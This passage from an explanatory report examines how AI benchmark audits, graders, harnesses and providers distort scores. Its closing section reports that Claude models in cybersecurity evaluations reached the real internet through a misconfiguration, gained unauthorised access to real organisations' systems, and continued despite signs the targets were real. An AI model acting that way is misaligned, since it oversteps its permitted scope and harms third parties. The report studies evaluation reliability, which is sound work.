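The totals still limit how closely the two reviews could have agreed. Agreement is highest if the engineers' 249 tasks include all 200 from the agent review. In that case, the reviews agree on 237 of the 286 tasks (83%), and Cohen's kappa is 0.51. Any smaller overlap would lower both figures. Auditors can therefore disagree substantially even when they study the same tasks with plenty of evidence.

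The engineers and the agent review differed most on tests that let incomplete work pass. The engineers chose this as the most common issue for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agent review. The agent review may therefore have missed many of the flaws that make models look better than they are.

The higher count isn't necessarily correct. The engineers reviewed only tasks that a filter had flagged as suspicious, which could have made them expect faults. They formed their own judgment first but could then consult the automated analysis, so the reviews weren't fully independent.

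Organisers can test an audit with the same controls as any other grader. They could mix in tasks known to be sound, along with copies containing planted faults, and not tell the reviewers which are which. The results would show how often reviewers raise false alarms and miss faults.

They could also review a random sample of the 445 tasks that the filter did not select. If 10 of 100 sampled tasks were broken, the engineers' estimate for the whole benchmark would rise from 34% to about 40%, with a 95% interval of roughly 37% to 45% that accounts only for sampling error.

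### Wrong verdicts on computer-use agents

Computer-use agents operate websites and desktop software by clicking and typing. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* audited 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures.

| Benchmark | Failed runs reviewed | Grader rejected good work | Broken task | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
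| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 5 |

Of the 150 verdicts, 23 were wrong (15.3%, 95% interval 10.4% to 22.0%). In WebArena, an agent correctly listed five book recommendations, but the grader failed it. In AssistantBench, an agent looking for a restaurant ran into a search engine error and then a CAPTCHA. Improving the grader would fix only the WebArena problem.

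The estimated share of wrong verdicts depends on who labelled the runs. Claude Sonnet and GPT-5.5 labelled all 150 runs. Two groups of people then labelled 104 of them, including every run on which the models had disagreed about the verdict or the cause. On those 104 runs, Claude Sonnet judged 7.7% of the verdicts wrong, GPT-5.5 judged 13.5% wrong, and the two human groups judged 13.5% and 20.2% wrong. Those runs were harder than average, so disagreement would probably be smaller across all 150.

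Audit results also depend on the evidence the auditor sees. Without screenshots, GPT-5.5 identified 8 wrongly rejected runs instead of 14, and Claude Sonnet identified 6 instead of 10. An auditor with only the text logs would have concluded that the graders were more accurate than they were.

Because the study reviewed only failures, its findings aren't enough to correct an agent's success rate. If an agent passed 40 of 100 tasks and the grader wrongly rejected 10.7% of the 60 failures, the agent deserved about six more passes. But if the grader also wrongly accepted 15% of the 40 passes, the agent deserved six fewer, and the two errors would roughly cancel.

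WebArena's grading has errors in both directions. The computer-use study found that the benchmark's grader had rejected good work in 5 of 23 failed runs, while Zhu and colleagues found that problems in its text matching overstated agents' performance by 5.2%. Neither audit alone measures the benchmark's net error.

### Why audit rates are not field-wide error rates

Auditors usually look where they expect to find problems. This uses their time well, but the error rates they find apply only to what they selected.

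| Audit | What the auditors selected | Share with faults | What the share leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Problems that o3 often failed | 59.4% | The other 362 problems |
| SWE-bench Pro | Tasks that looked suspicious to a filter | 69.9% or 87.1% | The other 445 tasks |
| Computer-use agents | Runs scored as failures | 15.3% | Runs scored as passes |
| Agentic Benchmark Checklist | Popular open benchmarks | 7 of 10 for each kind of validity | Less popular benchmarks |

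Auditing only the tasks that a filter selects can greatly distort the estimated share of broken tasks. In a hypothetical benchmark of 1,000 tasks, 100 are broken. A filter selects 80 of the broken tasks and 45 of the 900 sound ones. An audit that makes no mistakes finds that 80 of the 125 selected tasks, or 64%, are broken. Dividing 80 by all 1,000 tasks gives 8%, which is too low because the filter missed 20 broken tasks. The true rate of 10% lies between the two figures, and estimating it requires also auditing a random sample of the unselected tasks.

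The choice of cases also affects which faults an audit can find. Problems that models keep failing are good for finding tests that are too strict but poor for finding tests that are too lenient. An audit of failures can therefore make a benchmark seem to mostly underrate models, even if the benchmark accepts as many wrong solutions as it rejects correct ones.

The same problem arises with whole benchmarks. Researchers tend to audit well-known ones, and audits that find serious faults are more likely to attract attention, so averaging the published rates would not give an error rate for AI benchmarks in general.

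### Software patches that stop the crash but not the bug

Another way to audit a benchmark is to regrade the same work with a stricter test. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) does this for security repairs, which many benchmarks accept if a known malicious input no longer crashes the program.

The researchers collected 112 past bugs from 84 projects. They checked each AI-written repair against the crashing input, the project's existing tests and the new tests the maintainers wrote for their own repair.

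| Model | Stopped the crash | Passed existing tests | Passed maintainers' new tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% |

About a third of the Opus 4.7 repairs that stopped the crash failed the maintainers' new tests. The existing tests missed most of these failures, since nearly every repair passed them.

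One bug caused a built-in PHP function that lists the values between two endpoints to crash when one endpoint was a number and the other was an empty list. A repair that returns an error unless both endpoints are text would stop the crash and pass the existing tests. But it would also reject a number paired with a numeral stored as text, such as 9.9 and "0", which PHP is supposed to accept. The maintainers' new test checks that PHP still accepts such pairs.

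The true share of good repairs by Opus 4.7 could be higher than 60.7%. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified showed that maintainers' tests can reject correct repairs, and Le and colleagues acknowledge that some of their tests may be too narrow. The PHP case shows, however, that at least some failures on such tests are real.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *PatchBench* without relying on those tests alone. They manually checked the reference repair for each of 213 tasks, then tested agents' repairs on additional crashing inputs and compared the repaired programs' behaviour on ordinary inputs with that of the reference version. The top three agents stopped more than 97% of the original crashes, but only 75% to 82% of their repairs survived the additional crashing inputs. About half also preserved the program's normal behaviour.

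Across 11 agents, checking only for the original crash inflated the success rate by a factor of 1.83 on average. That factor may not apply to ordinary bugs, because Shen and colleagues deliberately chose cases in which the fault was outside the functions listed in the crash report. Still, both studies undermine the claim that an agent can be trusted to secure software because it stops over 90% of known crashes. A company that relied on that figure could install patches that leave the vulnerability open or break other features.

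### Harness settings and model providers

Two teams can get different scores for the same model even if an audit finds nothing wrong with the tasks or the grader. Le and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4 on their 112 bugs with and without instructions for building and testing each project. On the 25 bugs in C and C++, where each project has its own build procedure, the instructions raised the share of crashes stopped from 72% to 92%. The share barely changed for the other two languages.

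The 20-point rise amounts to only five bugs, and each condition ran once. Even if those five were the only results that changed, a five-to-none split would occur by chance about one time in 16. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but the explanation is plausible because an agent that can build a program can test its own repair.

They also found harness faults that marked good work as failed. Some agents updated a test file while fixing a bug. The harness then could not merge the maintainers' changes into the same file, so it recorded a failure. In one full run, these conflicts affected as many as 32% of cases. Restoring the original test files before grading fixes the problem.

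Another fault did not appear in the agent's own log. Before each command, the agent software Claude Code sent a safety query to a second model that the harness had not been set up to reach. Each query timed out after about two minutes, so agents that issued many commands could run out of time. The researchers found the cause only by reading the record of requests to the models.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs many benchmarks, found that changing the *scaffold* (the tools and control loop that turn a model into an agent) moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 percentage points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. A difference of that size between two models means little if they used different scaffolds.

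Smaller differences in scores may be due to chance. Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, and one model's average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. Epoch AI found no statistically significant difference between the settings. With so few questions, a score of 77% has a standard error of about 3 points.

The choice of provider had a much larger effect on some models. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes a chart in which GLM-4.6 scored around 80% on GPQA Diamond through some providers and below 40% through others. Some providers rejected requests, returned empty answers or cut answers short. GPT-OSS was tested through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to providers. One provider did not receive the correct setting from OpenRouter for how long the model should reason,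 so the low, medium and high settings gave the same performance.

Part of the gap came from how Epoch AI scored failed requests in this experiment. It retried each one up to three times, then counted it as a wrong answer. Under this rule, a model that answers 80% of questions correctly scores 40% if half of its requests fail. Epoch AI used the rule to show the effect of unreliable providers, and it normally resolves such errors before publishing a score.

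In a test of dangerous knowledge, the same rule would make a model look safer whenever its provider was unreliable, because failed requests would count as evidence that the model lacks the knowledge. To prevent this, the team should report the number of failed requests separately and repeat the test through the developer's own service, if its data policy allows it.

### Tracing the runs that a fault affected

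When an audit finds a fault, the next task is to identify the runs that the fault affected. Reviews of cybersecurity tests in 2026 showed that this can be difficult even for a company that keeps its logs.

In these tests, a model tries to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The prompts told Anthropic's Claude models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left some test machines, built by the evaluation company Irregular, connected to it. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew until Anthropic reread its logs in July, after OpenAI disclosed a separate incident.

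Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search of 141,006 runs in which a model might have reached the internet. The search found three incidents, involving six runs, in which models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by then had not noticed the intrusions.

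The earlier search had missed a group of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic discovered these runs in August while preparing records for METR, an independent evaluation organisation, and they contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million logs for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. An initial scan selected 9.2 million logs, which Claude reviewed. This search found the four known incidents again but no others of similar or greater severity.

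The search found all four known incidents, which is a useful check, but four cases are too few to measure its sensitivity. A method that finds only 40% of such incidents would still find all four about one time in 40. The result is stronger evidence that such incidents were rare than that none remain.

The search would have been much easier if the harness had tested the network connection at the start of each run and saved the result. Anthropic could then have listed every run with a connection and read those first. Logging the intended setting would not have helped, because everyone believed the machines were isolated.

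A commentary in SC Media, a cybersecurity publication, proposes that evaluators keep a dated record of every run. The record would include the version of the harness or test environment, the network rules actually in effect, the permitted targets, the configuration of the model and its safeguards, and the location of the saved evidence. Customers could then ask whether a fault discovered in someone else's test had also affected theirs. This was a practical concern in 2026 because Irregular traced its customers' public disclosures to the same problem in one test scenario.

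Anthropic also needed the saved logs to distinguish the models' failures from the test's. In July, it described the incidents as closer to a failure of the harness and operations than of the models' alignment. After a more detailed investigation, it concluded that the models had also acted recklessly and disregarded evidence that the systems were real. The misconfiguration explains how the models reached the internet, but not why some continued after seeing signs that their targets were real. With only the scores, Anthropic could have repaired the network without discovering the models' reckless behavior.

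Ordinary benchmark scores need similar records. Epoch AI publishes task code that is very close to what it ran, and plans to link each run to the exact version. Until it does, an outsider who finds a bug in the published code can't be sure which past scores the bug affected. If a team can't tell whether a run used a faulty configuration, it should rerun the test or treat the result as undecided when it calculates an evidence bound.
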